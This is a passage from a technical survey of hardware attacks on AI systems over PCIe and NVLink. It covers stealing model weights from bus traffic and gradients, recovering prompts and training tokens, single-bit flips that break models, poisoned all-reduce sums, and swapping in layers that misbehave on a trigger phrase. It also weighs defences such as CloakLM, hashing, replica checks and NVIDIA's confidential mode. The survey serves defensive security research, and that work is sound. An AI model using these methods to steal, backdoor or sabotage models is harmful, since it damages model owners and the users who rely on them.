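The largest network that Zhu and colleagues rebuilt had 15 million parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples has more than 4,000 times as many. Whether Hermes would work on a model that large therefore has to be inferred, and only some of the differences between the two models help the attacker.

The first difficulty is the volume of traffic. The analyser in the Hermes experiments had 8 GB of memory, half for each direction. Zhu and colleagues found that even a 500 MB version of VGG16 would produce slightly more traffic than the analyser could hold, because PCIe and the GPU generate so much additional data. On an eight-GPU server, each GPU receives 17.5 GB of the language model's weights, over four times the 4 GB available for that direction, before any overhead. Zhu and colleagues suggested using an analyser with 64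 GB, or recording different layers on different runs and combining the results. They tested neither, but the second suits a language model well because its weights are the same each time the service restarts.

The recorder may not need to match the link's full speed. Jain and colleagues measured PCIe traffic while a language model loaded onto an L40S GPU, and it peaked at about 6 GB/s on a link capable of 32 GB/s. At that rate, 17.5 GB would take about three seconds to transfer. The weights then stay in GPU memory, so an attacker who arrived later would have to wait for a restart or cause one.

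Tensor parallelism also hinders the attacker, because one GPU's slice of the layers is not a working model. The attacker would need to tap all eight GPUs, or move one tap from GPU to GPU and record a restart at each.

The software has also changed since Zhu and colleagues used TensorFlow with CUDA 10.1, an old version of NVIDIA's GPU software. Even then, the positions of settings within commands varied between their three cards. An attacker would have to repeat the offline phase for current hardware and software. Language-model servers also often use CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of kernel launches once and then replay it, so fewer individual launch commands cross the link while the model is running. The recorded sequence presumably still has to reach the GPU, so a tap in place from the start might capture it.

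An attacker may no longer need the kernels to work out a model's structure. Many language models use published designs, in which dozens of layers have the same shape, and popular serving programs such as vLLM are open source. An attacker could load a public model of the same design with the same software, record how it crosses PCIe, and match the blocks captured from the victim against that recording. A secret design or an unusual number format would make this harder.

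An experiment on stolen GPU memory gives some evidence that raw weights are easy to recognise. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attacker who shares a GPU with the victim and gains access to its memory through Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. The attacker calculated simple statistics for each layer of a stolen model, such as the mean and the share of zeros, and compared them with those of known models. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 had a similarity of at least 0.99 to their own base models, where 1 is a perfect match, and at most 0.29 to other model families. The test identified a model's family but did not rebuild a working model. Because the data came from memory, the test also did not address the problem of capturing and ordering PCIe packets.

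### Recovering weights from gradients

An eavesdropper could also use traffic between GPUs to obtain the weights. In ordinary data-parallel training, the GPUs exchange gradients but not weights. The optimiser, the part of the training software that updates the weights, then applies the same rule on every GPU. An eavesdropper who knows the rule, the weights before the update and the summed gradients can calculate the new weights.

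AdamW, a common optimiser, shows what a listener would need. For each weight w it keeps two running averages, m of the gradients and v of their squares. When a new summed gradient g arrives, it performs three updates:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λw)

Here m̂ and v̂ are m and v after a correction that depends on the step number and the two β values. The trainer chooses the learning rate η, the two β values, ε and λ. Both averages start at zero, so at the first step the only unknown is g. Once the listener has g, they can use the formulas to compute new values for m, v and w, which they then use for the next step. Repeating this for every step gives the final weights.

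*Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reconstructs a model's state from copied network traffic, though for backup rather than eavesdropping. Training jobs on thousands of GPUs often fail, and saving the model's state interrupts the work. In Checkmate, a network switch instead copies the summed gradients to separate machines without GPUs, which use them to update their own copy of the model. If the training job fails, it can resume from that copy.

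Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that the copies were correct by training an image classifier, ResNet152, on four GPU machines, with one machine maintaining the copy. They compared the weights and the optimiser's values after each step and found no difference to the eighth decimal place. In another run of 500 steps, they stopped training at every second step and restored it from the copy. The training loss was identical to that of an uninterrupted run.

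Updating the copy takes little computing power because the listener does not have to process the training data. One machine with 28 CPU cores could update a 6.7-billion-parameter model in about half a second, fast enough to keep up with 12 A100 GPUs in one of the tested configurations. For the 70-billion-parameter model, storing w, m and v as 32-bit numbers would take 840 GB, which fits in the memory of a large server. The listener can discard each gradient after using it, so there is no need to store the traffic of the whole run.

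Checkmate (Bhardwaj et al.) modifies NCCL to mark the finished sums and reserves switch ports to avoid losing packets. An eavesdropper with a hidden tap would have neither advantage, and would have to tell finished sums from partial ones and work out which layer each block belongs to. This is probably possible for an attacker who knows the software's configuration, because NCCL sends its blocks in a predictable order, which Checkmate also relies on.

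How much an eavesdropper could reconstruct also depends on where the tap is. In a single ring, each GPU sends or receives every finished sum, so recording both directions at one GPU would capture them all. But NCCL often runs several rings in parallel over different links or network cards, and a tap on one of them would capture only part of the gradients. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their system on Ethernet, not NVLink. They note that gradients in large training jobs usually have to cross the network between servers. Those gradients also cross PCIe on the way to a network card, and PCIe is easier to tap than NVLink.

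The listener also needs the starting weights. If a company fine-tunes a public model, these are available to everyone. In a new training run they are random, but PyTorch's usual data-parallel mode sends them from one GPU to all the others at the start, so a listener present from the beginning could record them. Missing a few later steps would leave only small errors in the copy, because AdamW typically changes each weight by no more than roughly the learning rate in one step. Later gradients do not correct these errors, but a thief, unlike a recovery system, might not need an exact copy.

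In fully sharded training, the weights themselves cross the links at every step, so an eavesdropper who can record a complete set needs neither the starting weights nor the history of the run. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose using the same traffic to save the state of sharded training, though they have not built this version. Jain and colleagues treat model theft as mainly a problem of inference, partly because the weights keep changing during training. These changes do not protect a model from an eavesdropper who can follow every update or who records the last few steps.

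### Recovering training data from gradients

A gradient depends on the examples that produced it, so it can reveal something about them. Attempting to recover the examples is called gradient inversion. Researchers have studied it mostly in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of data. The limits below follow from the mathematics of a single layer, not from experiments on captured GPU traffic.

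Suppose that a layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, and let δ measure how the model's error changes with each number in the layer's output. The gradient for W is then

G = δxᵀ

which means that every row of G is x multiplied by some number. With only one input, the listener can read off its direction from any row that is not all zeros. With T inputs, the gradient is a sum:

G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δ_T x_Tᵀ

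Each row is now a mixture of all the inputs, and the listener cannot simply read them off.

For a language model, the listener can still test guesses about which tokens a batch contained. In many models the input to the first layer depends only on the token, so a listener who knows the current weights can calculate the vector for every token in the vocabulary. The example model uses 8,192 numbers per token. If the batch contains far fewer than 8,192 tokens, the rows of G cover only a small part of all possible directions. That part contains the vector of every token in the batch and almost certainly no other token's vector, so the listener can identify the tokens in the batch. Recovering their order takes further work with the attention layers, where a token's values depend on the tokens before it.

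The test fails once the batch contains 8,192 or more different inputs to the layer, because the rows can then cover every direction. Large training runs combine millions of tokens in each step, which is far above this limit. Fine-tuning on a few short documents may stay below it.

A listener on a ring might try to catch one GPU's gradients before the others add theirs, but with eight GPUs, each sends only one eighth of its gradients unmixed. The listener would get 1,024 rows of an 8,192-row matrix. The test needs at least as many rows as there are different inputs, so it would work for roughly 1,000 tokens at most, and rounding to 16 bits would lower that limit further.

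The embedding table, which stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary, can leak information more directly through its gradient. A token that is absent from the batch contributes nothing to its row, so an eavesdropper can identify the tokens that did occur from the nonzero rows, even in the final summed gradient. These might include the name of a rare disease in a small batch of medical notes, but a batch of millions of tokens would contain most of the common vocabulary, so the list would reveal little. Some models also use the same table to produce their output, which makes nearly every row nonzero whatever the text.

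The same information may leak from sharded training. For simple optimisers, an eavesdropper can calculate the gradient from the difference between the weights before and after a step. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that for optimisers that track squared gradients, such as AdamW, this calculation requires solving a quadratic equation with two possible answers for each weight. The eavesdropper would need more information to choose between them, though recording the gradients directly would be simpler.

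### Recovering prompts from traffic

If the model is public, an eavesdropper on an unencrypted PCIe link only has to look up which word fragments the recorded token numbers stand for to read a prompt or an answer. A tap on NVLink does not normally record token numbers, but it does record activations, and the eavesdropper may be able to work out the prompt from those.

In a model that uses tensor parallelism, the first all-reduce produces 8,192 numbers for each token, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. An eavesdropper who has the model's weights can therefore recover the prompt from left to right. To find the first token, the eavesdropper runs the first attention block on every token in the vocabulary and picks the one whose result matches the captured numbers. The eavesdropper then repeats the search for each later token, using the tokens already found.

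By a rough estimate, this search would take a little over a minute on a GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the listener has to test 128 million candidates. An attention block with four 8,192 by 8,192 matrices has about 268 million weights, and each weight takes two operations per candidate. The total is about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, not counting the smaller amount of computation needed to relate each candidate to the earlier tokens.

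The listener would probably need only a few hundred of the 8,192 numbers in each token's result to tell one candidate from another, so tapping one of several links could be enough. Because of small rounding differences between GPUs, the listener would have to look for the closest match instead of an exact one. Activations from deeper in the model, such as those passed between pipeline stages, also contain information about the prompt, but testing a candidate against them requires running all the layers up to that point.

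The eavesdropper's main limit is access to the model's weights. Open models' weights are public, and an operator hosting a customer's private model may be able to steal its weights by one of the other methods. Without the weights, the eavesdropper could record the activations produced by known prompts and train a program to recover prompts from activations, though the results would be less certain. A busy server also processes many users' tokens together, so the eavesdropper must work out which activations belong to which conversation.

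### Hiding the layout of the weights

The obvious defence is to encrypt the links. Jain and colleagues developed CloakLM as an alternative for machines without encryption, and they also recommend adding it to confidential computing. It leaves the weights unencrypted but makes them harder to put in order. They aim to make rebuilding a stolen model cost more than training an equivalent one, but they do not promise secrecy.

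Language-model software normally loads layers in order and gives each one a large, continuous area of memory. CloakLM instead loads the layers in random order, assigns them random virtual addresses, and scatters the weights over the GPU's physical memory in 2 MB pages. It also fills unused PCIe capacity with meaningless data. The model still runs normally because the GPU keeps a table that translates virtual addresses to physical ones. CloakLM consists of about 300 lines of code in PyTorch and vLLM and requires no new hardware.

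Jain and colleagues first tested CloakLM against an attacker who copies GPU memory. On an unprotected server, they could put the pages of models of up to 11 GB back in order within about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not reorder the pages of even a 64 MB model in that time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of memory in continuous stretches fell from 91 to 2 per cent.

Their test against Hermes is weaker evidence. They had no PCIe analyser, so they recorded data transfers in software and converted the records into simulated PCIe traffic. The target was a small image classifier with two possible answers. They could rebuild it exactly when it was unprotected. When its layers were shuffled, the rebuilt classifier's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. They did not run the test on a language model.

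As Zhu and colleagues describe it, Hermes reads the weights' addresses from the commands that launch the kernels, and it can handle data scattered over physical memory. Jain and colleagues instead describe the attack as relying on layers arriving in order and on continuous areas of memory. Shuffling changes the addresses, but the launch commands have to contain the new ones, so the original attack might still find the weights. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that launch commands could reveal the order of the layers, but argue that CUDA Graphs remove most of this information. Nobody has tested that argument against a real tap that records the graph on its way to the GPU.

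The additional traffic slows an attacker who reads GPU memory over PCIe, because the reads have to compete for capacity. Jain and colleagues found that copying 48 GB took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. A passive tap uses no capacity, so it is not slowed down, but it would run out of memory sooner. At the 30 GB/s that CloakLM produced during loading, the 4 GB that the Hermes analyser had for each direction would fill in 0.13 seconds. An attacker could avoid this if the recorder can recognise and discard the meaningless packets fast enough.

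Jain and colleagues measured no added delay in text generation with CloakLM, and performance stayed stable when they reshuffled the memory every 1,500 iterations. CloakLM mainly slows start-up. Filling the PCIe link added 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion, a little over one second per billion. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 80 seconds longer to load. Scattering the pages adds about 1.5 seconds per GPU.

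Shuffling does not change the weights themselves, and this may be its greatest weakness. If the victim fine-tuned a public model, most weights will be close to the public ones, and an attacker could identify each stolen page by comparing it with pages of the original. The 140 GB of the example model make up about 70,000 pages, so comparing every stolen page with every public page would take about five billion comparisons, which is little work for a GPU if each comparison uses only a sample of the weights. The close match between fine-tuned models and their base models in *GPUBreach* suggests that this could work, although that experiment did not involve shuffled pages. Shuffling should better protect a model trained from scratch, because it has no public base model to compare with.

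The defence also requires a trustworthy host, because software that controls the host can read the address table and undo the shuffling. Prompts and answers still cross PCIe in plaintext. Jain and colleagues leave protecting training to future work.

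## What could an attacker achieve by altering data in transit?

An attacker who can change packets as well as record them could ruin a model or alter its behaviour while the service seems to run normally. It is unclear whether anyone has published a demonstration of altering model data live on PCIe or NVLink. The Hermes attack only recorded packets, and the experiments described below changed numbers in GPU memory or during a computation, not on a link. Those experiments show how much harm a wrong number can do inside a GPU, but not that an attacker could put it there by altering link traffic.

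### Checksums and keyed tags

PCIe's link checksum is a 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC), and its formula is linear as well as public. If an attacker flips a chosen set of bits d in a packet m, the checksum changes by an amount that depends only on d:

CRC(m ⊕ d) = CRC(m) ⊕ c(d)

The symbol ⊕ flips each bit of the first number where the second number has a 1. The attacker can compute c(d) in advance without knowing m, so an interposer does not have to hold the whole packet while it computes a new checksum. It can flip bits as they pass and then correct the checksum at the end.

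Encryption alone does not prevent this. AES-GCM encrypts plaintext p by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits k, which the key generates:

c = p ⊕ k

The receiver combines c with the same stream to get p back. If an attacker flips the bits d on the way, the receiver gets

(c ⊕ d) ⊕ k = p ⊕ d

The same bits flip in the decrypted data, although the attacker never learned k. An attacker who knows p, for instance because the model is public, can choose d to replace p with any other value. Encrypting the CRC along with the data does not prevent this, because the attacker can apply the correction c(d) to the encrypted checksum too. WEP, an early security standard for Wi-Fi, had this flaw.

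Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that encryption alone cannot stop changes to data in transit. They consider it highly improbable that such a change would have a predictable result, especially as the cipher's starting value differs for each message, but warn that it could cause silent errors. Without an authentication tag, their view on predictability would be too optimistic, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, even though a new starting value changes the keystream k.

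The authentication tag closes this gap. AES-GCM divides the encrypted message into 128-bit blocks C₁ to Cₙ and computes

tag = s ⊕ C₁Hⁿ⁺¹ ⊕ C₂Hⁿ ⊕ … ⊕ CₙH² ⊕ ℓH

where ℓ encodes the message's length and the multiplication is a special kind for 128-bit blocks. H is a secret number derived from the key, and s is another secret that changes with every message. Like the CRC, this formula is linear: changing the last block by d changes the tag by dH². However, an attacker who doesn't know H cannot calculate that correction. A blind guess at a full-length tag has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right.

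The message counter, which stops replay, determines s and k. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver uses its own count instead of a number sent with the message, so a message that arrives out of order also fails the check, as does one that follows a deleted message. The attacker can still stop the transfer, and NVIDIA leaves denial of service outside what its confidential mode protects against, but the owner at least sees an error. (IDE, the PCIe standard's own encryption, also uses AES-GCM, though its integrity protection has had flaws.)

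### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. For an exponent e and a fraction f, the value is

±(1 + f/128) × 2^(e − 127)

The closest bfloat16 number to 0.01 has e = 120 and f = 36. In binary, 120 is 01111000. Changing the first 0 to a 1 raises e to 248, and the weight becomes about 1.28 × 2¹²¹, or 3.4 × 10³⁶. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of hardware errors in training, gives the general rule. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0, starting with the least significant, changing bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same amount.

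| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.01 | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Second exponent bit | 5.4 × 10⁻²² |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.014 |
| Sign bit | −0.01 |

Nearly all the weights in a typical model lie between −2 and 2, and every weight in that range has a 0 as its top exponent bit. An attacker who only wants to break the model therefore has billions of bits to choose from. The effect is milder in FP16, another 16-bit format, because it has only five exponent bits. Flipping the top one changes 0.01 to about 655.

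### Changing weights as they load

A changed weight affects every answer until the operator reloads the model. Banerjee and colleagues list misclassification and misinformation among the possible results of tampering with weights. The best evidence from real hardware is *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), which used Rowhammer to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000. The attacker shared the GPU with the victim and could run programs on it, and the memory's error correction was off.

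Lin and colleagues damaged weights at random. They made 50 attempts on each of five image classifiers, moving the victim's data by a random distance each time so that a different weight landed on the faulty memory cell. Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight cut the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet50, from 80 per cent to under 0.1 per cent in the worst attempt. On average, it took eight attempts to reduce a classifier's accuracy by more than 99 per cent. Flips in the fraction bits made almost no difference. They found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080, so whether the attack works depends heavily on the GPU's memory.

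An attacker on the link could alter any chosen bit without depending on faulty memory cells. Error-correcting memory would not detect the change, because it computes its check bits when data arrives and would store an altered weight as if it were correct.

Language models can be just as fragile. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that reduces a language model to nearly random guessing by flipping a single bit. The changed weight stays within the normal range for its layer, so a search for extreme values would miss it. By contrast, flipping an exponent bit can produce invalid numbers that stop the program and reveal the attack. *TFL* (2026), which proposes a more targeted attack, notes that SBFA worked on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. It also describes the SilentStriker attack, which makes a model's answers wrong but keeps its language fluent.

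Bit flips can also raise a model's running costs. In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four flips made language models write much longer answers. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the attacker needed only four sample prompts to choose the bits. The model's answers to all 100 test prompts then reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

These attacks on language models generally choose which bits to change by calculating how the model's error varies with each weight, so the attacker must know the weights. The weights of open models are public. With a private model, an attacker on the link could record the weights during one start-up, search for the best bit offline, and change it at the next restart. To change it, the interposer would have to recognise the packet containing that bit as it passed.

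Research on bit flips focuses on small changes, partly because methods such as Rowhammer can flip only a few bits. An interposer doesn't have this limit. In principle, it could replace whole layers with versions the attacker had trained to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, but it would need fast storage for the replacement weights and would have to keep up with the link. The GPU's kernels also cross PCIe, so an attacker might change the program instead of the model.

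### Altering an all-reduce

During training, an attacker could instead alter the gradients, which the GPUs combine at every step. The effect depends on when the change happens in the all-reduce. For example, in the earlier ring of three GPUs, if GPU 0 has the value 2 for a single gradient, GPU 1 has 3 and GPU 2 has 4, the correct sum is 9.

In the summing phase, GPU 0 sends its 2 to GPU 1, which adds 3 and sends 5 to GPU 2. GPU 2 adds 4 and gets 9. In the distribution phase, GPU 2 sends the 9 to GPU 0, which passes it on to GPU 1. The table shows each GPU's final value if an attacker adds 100 to the number sent over one link.

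| Link on which the attacker adds 100 | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPU 1 to GPU 2, summing phase | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| GPU 2 to GPU 0, distribution phase | 109 | 109 | 9 |
| GPU 0 to GPU 1, distribution phase | 9 | 109 | 9 |

A change in the summing phase becomes part of the total. Every GPU then makes the same wrong update, so the copies of the model (replicas) stay identical and comparing them does not reveal the change. A change in the distribution phase makes the replicas disagree, but a majority vote may still pick the wrong value, as in the third row. In a ring of eight GPUs, for example, changing the first of the seven distribution transfers would leave only one GPU with the correct sum.

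In fully sharded training, each finished gradient sum goes only to the GPU that stores the matching weights. If that GPU holds the only copy, altering data during summing corrupts that sum, and there is no replica to compare it with.

Research on accidental errors supports the distinction between the two phases. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* studies silent hardware and network errors that corrupt the exchange without stopping the job. Workers then apply inconsistent updates and their copies of the model diverge, which slows training or prevents it from converging. The proposed remedy, PAFT, periodically resynchronises the copies. That would repair disagreements from the distribution phase, but it would preserve an error from the summing phase because every copy already has the same error.

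*Agora* (2026), which trained a language model over the internet, measured failures in gathering values separately from failures in returning them because their consequences differ. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) also uses a separate defence for each phase, and its method limits how far workers can drift apart, however long training lasts. Both papers deal with missing data, which software can notice more easily than a plausible but false number.

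### Poisoned gradients

An all-reduce has no defence against a bad contribution, because it adds up whatever it receives. *Flag Aggregator* (2023) classes the plain average as non-robust against malicious or faulty workers, which researchers call Byzantine. If the honest gradients sum to G, a malicious worker who knows G can make the total T by sending T − G. An attacker on a link can shift the total by a chosen amount d without knowing G, by adding d to any partial sum.

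*Fault Tolerant ML* (2024) describes the usual remedy, robust aggregation rules that limit the influence of malicious or faulty updates. These rules generally need to compare each worker's gradient with the others, but a ring all-reduce sums the gradients as they pass between GPUs, so no GPU has all the separate gradients. The research also assumes that the attacker controls only some of the workers, so the rule can rely on the rest. But a single change to a partial sum may affect the contributions of several honest workers.

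An attacker could alter gradients to train the model on text of their choosing. The gradient of a sum of errors is the sum of their gradients, so if the attacker calculates a gradient from their own text and adds it to the partial sum, the model updates as if that text had been in the training batch. The attacker would need the current weights, which they could obtain by following the updates as Checkmate does. They would also need enough computing power to keep up with the training run. No experiment described here tested this on a link, but the mathematics is the same as for poisoned training data.

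An attacker could much more easily waste the trainer's work. Most large training runs use gradient clipping. If the combined size ‖g‖ of all the gradients exceeds a limit τ, the software multiplies every gradient by τ/‖g‖. Flipping the top exponent bit of a gradient of 0.000001 turns it into about 3 × 10³². Its square is too large for a 32-bit number, so the software may calculate ‖g‖ as infinite. It would then multiply every gradient by τ/∞, which is zero.

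Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) identified this problem in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. They worked with one GPU but reasoned that, in distributed training, one corrupted replica could discard the work of thousands of others for that step. The optimiser would continue using only its running average of past gradients. An attacker who flipped one bit at every step might therefore stop a model from learning without causing a crash.

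Without clipping, one huge gradient would damage the weight it belongs to. With AdamW and the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999), the weight would move by about 3.2 times the learning rate at once, and by about 32 times in total as the gradient's effect on the running average of gradients faded. The average of squared gradients would then hold the weight almost still, for about 20,000 steps if the false gradient were a million times the normal size. If the gradient's square overflowed to infinity, the weight would stop changing. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stall this way.

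### Evidence from faulty hardware

Large training runs already experience silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's report that such corruption caused six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 GPUs, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), such faults caused 1.4 per cent of Llama 3's unexpected GPU interruptions.

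These faults could hide an attack, because engineers who found a wrong number would probably suspect a defective chip first. Testing the chip might not rule out a defect. *SDCs in the Wild*, a ByteDance study of 23 defective GPUs, found that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective devices.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of real faults using 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service. The study trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time. Its compiler made healthy machines produce exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from a fault.

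The gradients on the faulty machines differed from the correct ones by at most 5.1 per cent. During pre-training, the loss (the model's error on its training text) looked normal, but the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine. Fine-tuning was riskier. On one question-answering task, the loss spiked on three machines. Two of the models recovered, but the third spike came near the end of training and left the model with zero accuracy. An attacker, unlike a random hardware fault, could wait until the last few steps to alter the data.

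Altenbernd and colleagues introduced faults by flipping bits during matrix multiplications on one L40S GPU. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss, and errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did much more damage than errors in the forward pass. In their longer runs, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average. They introduced faults far more often than faults occur in a real data centre, so the result indicates the damage per fault rather than the likely total damage.

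Xia and colleagues injected faults into different parts of two small language models, with 124 and 135 million parameters, corrupting 100,000 numbers at a time in 1 per cent of the training steps. Faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest lasting changes. Faults elsewhere in the forward pass often caused a larger disturbance that faded. With tensor parallelism, each GPU normally computes its own queries and keys, so these vectors do not cross NVLink. But in fully sharded training, the weights that produce them do, and an attacker might cause the same kind of error by changing those weights in transit.

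### Changing prompts and answers

Altering an input or output takes less skill than altering a weight, because tokens cross PCIe as plain numbers. An attacker could remove an instruction not to reveal something, or change a sum of money in the model's answer. The user would have little reason to suspect the link, since language models make mistakes anyway and often give different answers to the same question.

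The effect of changing an output token depends on the serving software. If the GPU keeps its own copy of the token, the user sees the false token but the model continues from the real one. If the host sends the token back to the GPU, the model continues from the false one.

Most such changes affect a single conversation. But services may store the KV cache for text that opens many conversations, such as the operator's instructions, and reuse it across users. An attacker who altered those instructions before the GPU processed them, or altered the cache as it moved between GPUs, could affect every conversation that uses the stored copy.

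On NVLink, an attacker could instead change activations. Researchers can steer a language model in software by adding chosen numbers to the activations in one layer. An attacker might do the same to the partial sums in that layer's all-reduce, so that all GPUs continue with the same altered values. The attacker would have to know the model well enough to choose the numbers, then find that layer's traffic for every token.

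### Detecting changes without encryption

An operator can check the weights after loading by having the GPU compute a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, of the data in its own memory. Hashing the file on disk or in host memory would miss changes made on the way to the GPU. An attacker has no practical way to alter the weights without changing their SHA-256 hash, which is not true of a CRC. The expected hash has to come from a trusted machine that loads the model in the same way, since software often converts or rearranges weights during loading.

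The GPU's answer also crosses PCIe on its way back to the host, so an attacker who changed the weights there could replace the answer with the expected hash. The check works if the attacker can reach only NVLink, or if the GPU can sign its answer with a key the attacker does not have. Even then, it covers the weights only at the moment the GPU computes the hash, and it does not detect changes to prompts or activations.

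Comparing replicas during training adds little overhead and can expose a change in the distribution phase. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that checksums of the weights do not address errors that arise during the computation and then spread through gradient aggregation. Comparing replicas would miss the altered sum in the earlier example for the same reason.

Recomputation can find errors that all replicas share. Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden jumps in the size of weight updates and repeat any suspicious step. In tests with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, this brought the final loss back to its fault-free level and slowed training by about 1 per cent. The check can run after the GPUs have combined their gradients, so it might also detect a large change made on a link, but a small change at every step could stay below the detection threshold.

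Repeating a step also works only if the fault does not recur. Altenbernd and colleagues did not inject faults during the repeat in these tests, but an attacker could make the same change twice. Xia and colleagues compute the queries and keys twice and compare short fingerprints of the results. Both computations use the same weights, so the results would agree even if an attacker had altered those weights on the way to the GPU. The researchers' full system, which also monitors other parts of the model, adds 1.65 to 6.76 per cent to the running time.

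Ma and colleagues propose an additional replica that repeats the work of one group of GPUs at each step and compares the gradients. With 100 groups, it would check each group about once every 100 steps. It could detect a group that computed its gradients wrongly, but detecting a change to a partial sum further along the ring would need a separate check. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 35 million GPU hours at ByteDance and describes a two-stage system meant to avoid the high overhead or low accuracy of earlier methods. Both methods target faulty hardware rather than an attacker.

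Any comparison of two runs also has to allow for rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results. *TTrace* (2025), a tool for finding software errors in distributed training, sets thresholds to separate those errors from normal rounding. An attacker who kept each change below the threshold could disguise the changes as rounding noise, but would have less influence over the model.

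Monitoring the loss takes almost no extra computation, but it is the least reliable of these methods. The loss looked normal on Ma and colleagues' faulty machines while the weights drifted, and it barely changed at first under the query and key faults that Xia and colleagues found most harmful in the long run. Once a model is in service, there is usually no loss to monitor, but the operator can run test questions at intervals, which should expose a model reduced to random guessing, and can track the length of answers to catch an attack like BitHydra's. Neither check is likely to find a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains the attacker's phrase.

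## How does NVIDIA's confidential computing protect traffic over PCIe?

When a confidential VM uses a GPU in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the two encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange over PCIe, using keys the host never holds. NVIDIA's driver and libraries handle this, so most existing AI programs run without changes.

The mode should defeat bus interposers but not sophisticated physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur also list software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, and attempts to restore old software or data among the threats it covers. A hostile host can still cut the GPU's power or the customer's network connection. These are NVIDIA's claims about its own product. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University presented a detailed outside study of the mode at the MLSys conference in 2026.

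### Agreeing on session keys

The VM and the GPU must agree on a shared secret before any weights can move between them. They do this through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), which lets a host authenticate a device and set up session keys with it. The NVIDIA driver inside the VM starts the exchange, and the GPU System Processor responds.

The two sides use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which produces a shared secret over a link that others can read. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime number p and a second number g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of gᵃ after division by p. The GPU picks its own secret b and sends the remainder of gᵇ. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

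(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ (mod p)

An eavesdropper sees both transmitted numbers but cannot practically calculate the result without a or b. An interposer that can change messages might run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then relay data between them. To prevent this, SPDM requires the device to sign the exchange with a key that its certificate confirms.

The driver and the GPU derive all their session keys from this master secret. Key derivation usually feeds the secret and a different label for each key into a one-way function, so someone who learned one key could not work out the others. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100.

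| Part of the GPU | What its keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | Commands and replies, small memory transfers, reports of memory faults | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Data and signed commands from the VM, including commands to erase memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data moving to and from GPU memory | 32 |

A copy engine is a circuit that moves data in and out of GPU memory. Each copy engine has one pair of keys for applications and another for the driver. Within each pair, one key protects data going to the GPU and the other protects data coming back, so eight copy engines use 32 keys. Because the directions have separate keys, an attacker cannot send the GPU's own output back to it and pass it off as input from the VM. A compromised application that leaked its keys would not expose the driver's transfers.

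### Moving a block of weights

For example, a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 16-bit weights (134 MB) starts in the VM's private memory, which the GPU cannot read. It has to pass through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary host memory that the VM shares with the GPU. The hypervisor can also read this buffer, so the VM must encrypt the weights before placing them there.

1. NVIDIA's CUDA software encrypts the weights inside the VM, using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key for data on its way to the GPU. The result is ciphertext of the same length, plus an authentication tag.
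2. The software puts the ciphertext and the tag in the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU reads them over PCIe by direct memory access.
4. The copy engine checks the tag and reports an error if it is wrong.
5. If the tag is correct, the decrypted weights go into the compute protected region, a large part of GPU memory that the host cannot access.

The software may split a matrix this large into several messages, each with its own tag. A copy engine encrypts results before they leave the protected region, and the VM decrypts them. This account combines NVIDIA's description with what Gu and colleagues inferred, because the CUDA software that handles weights is closed source.

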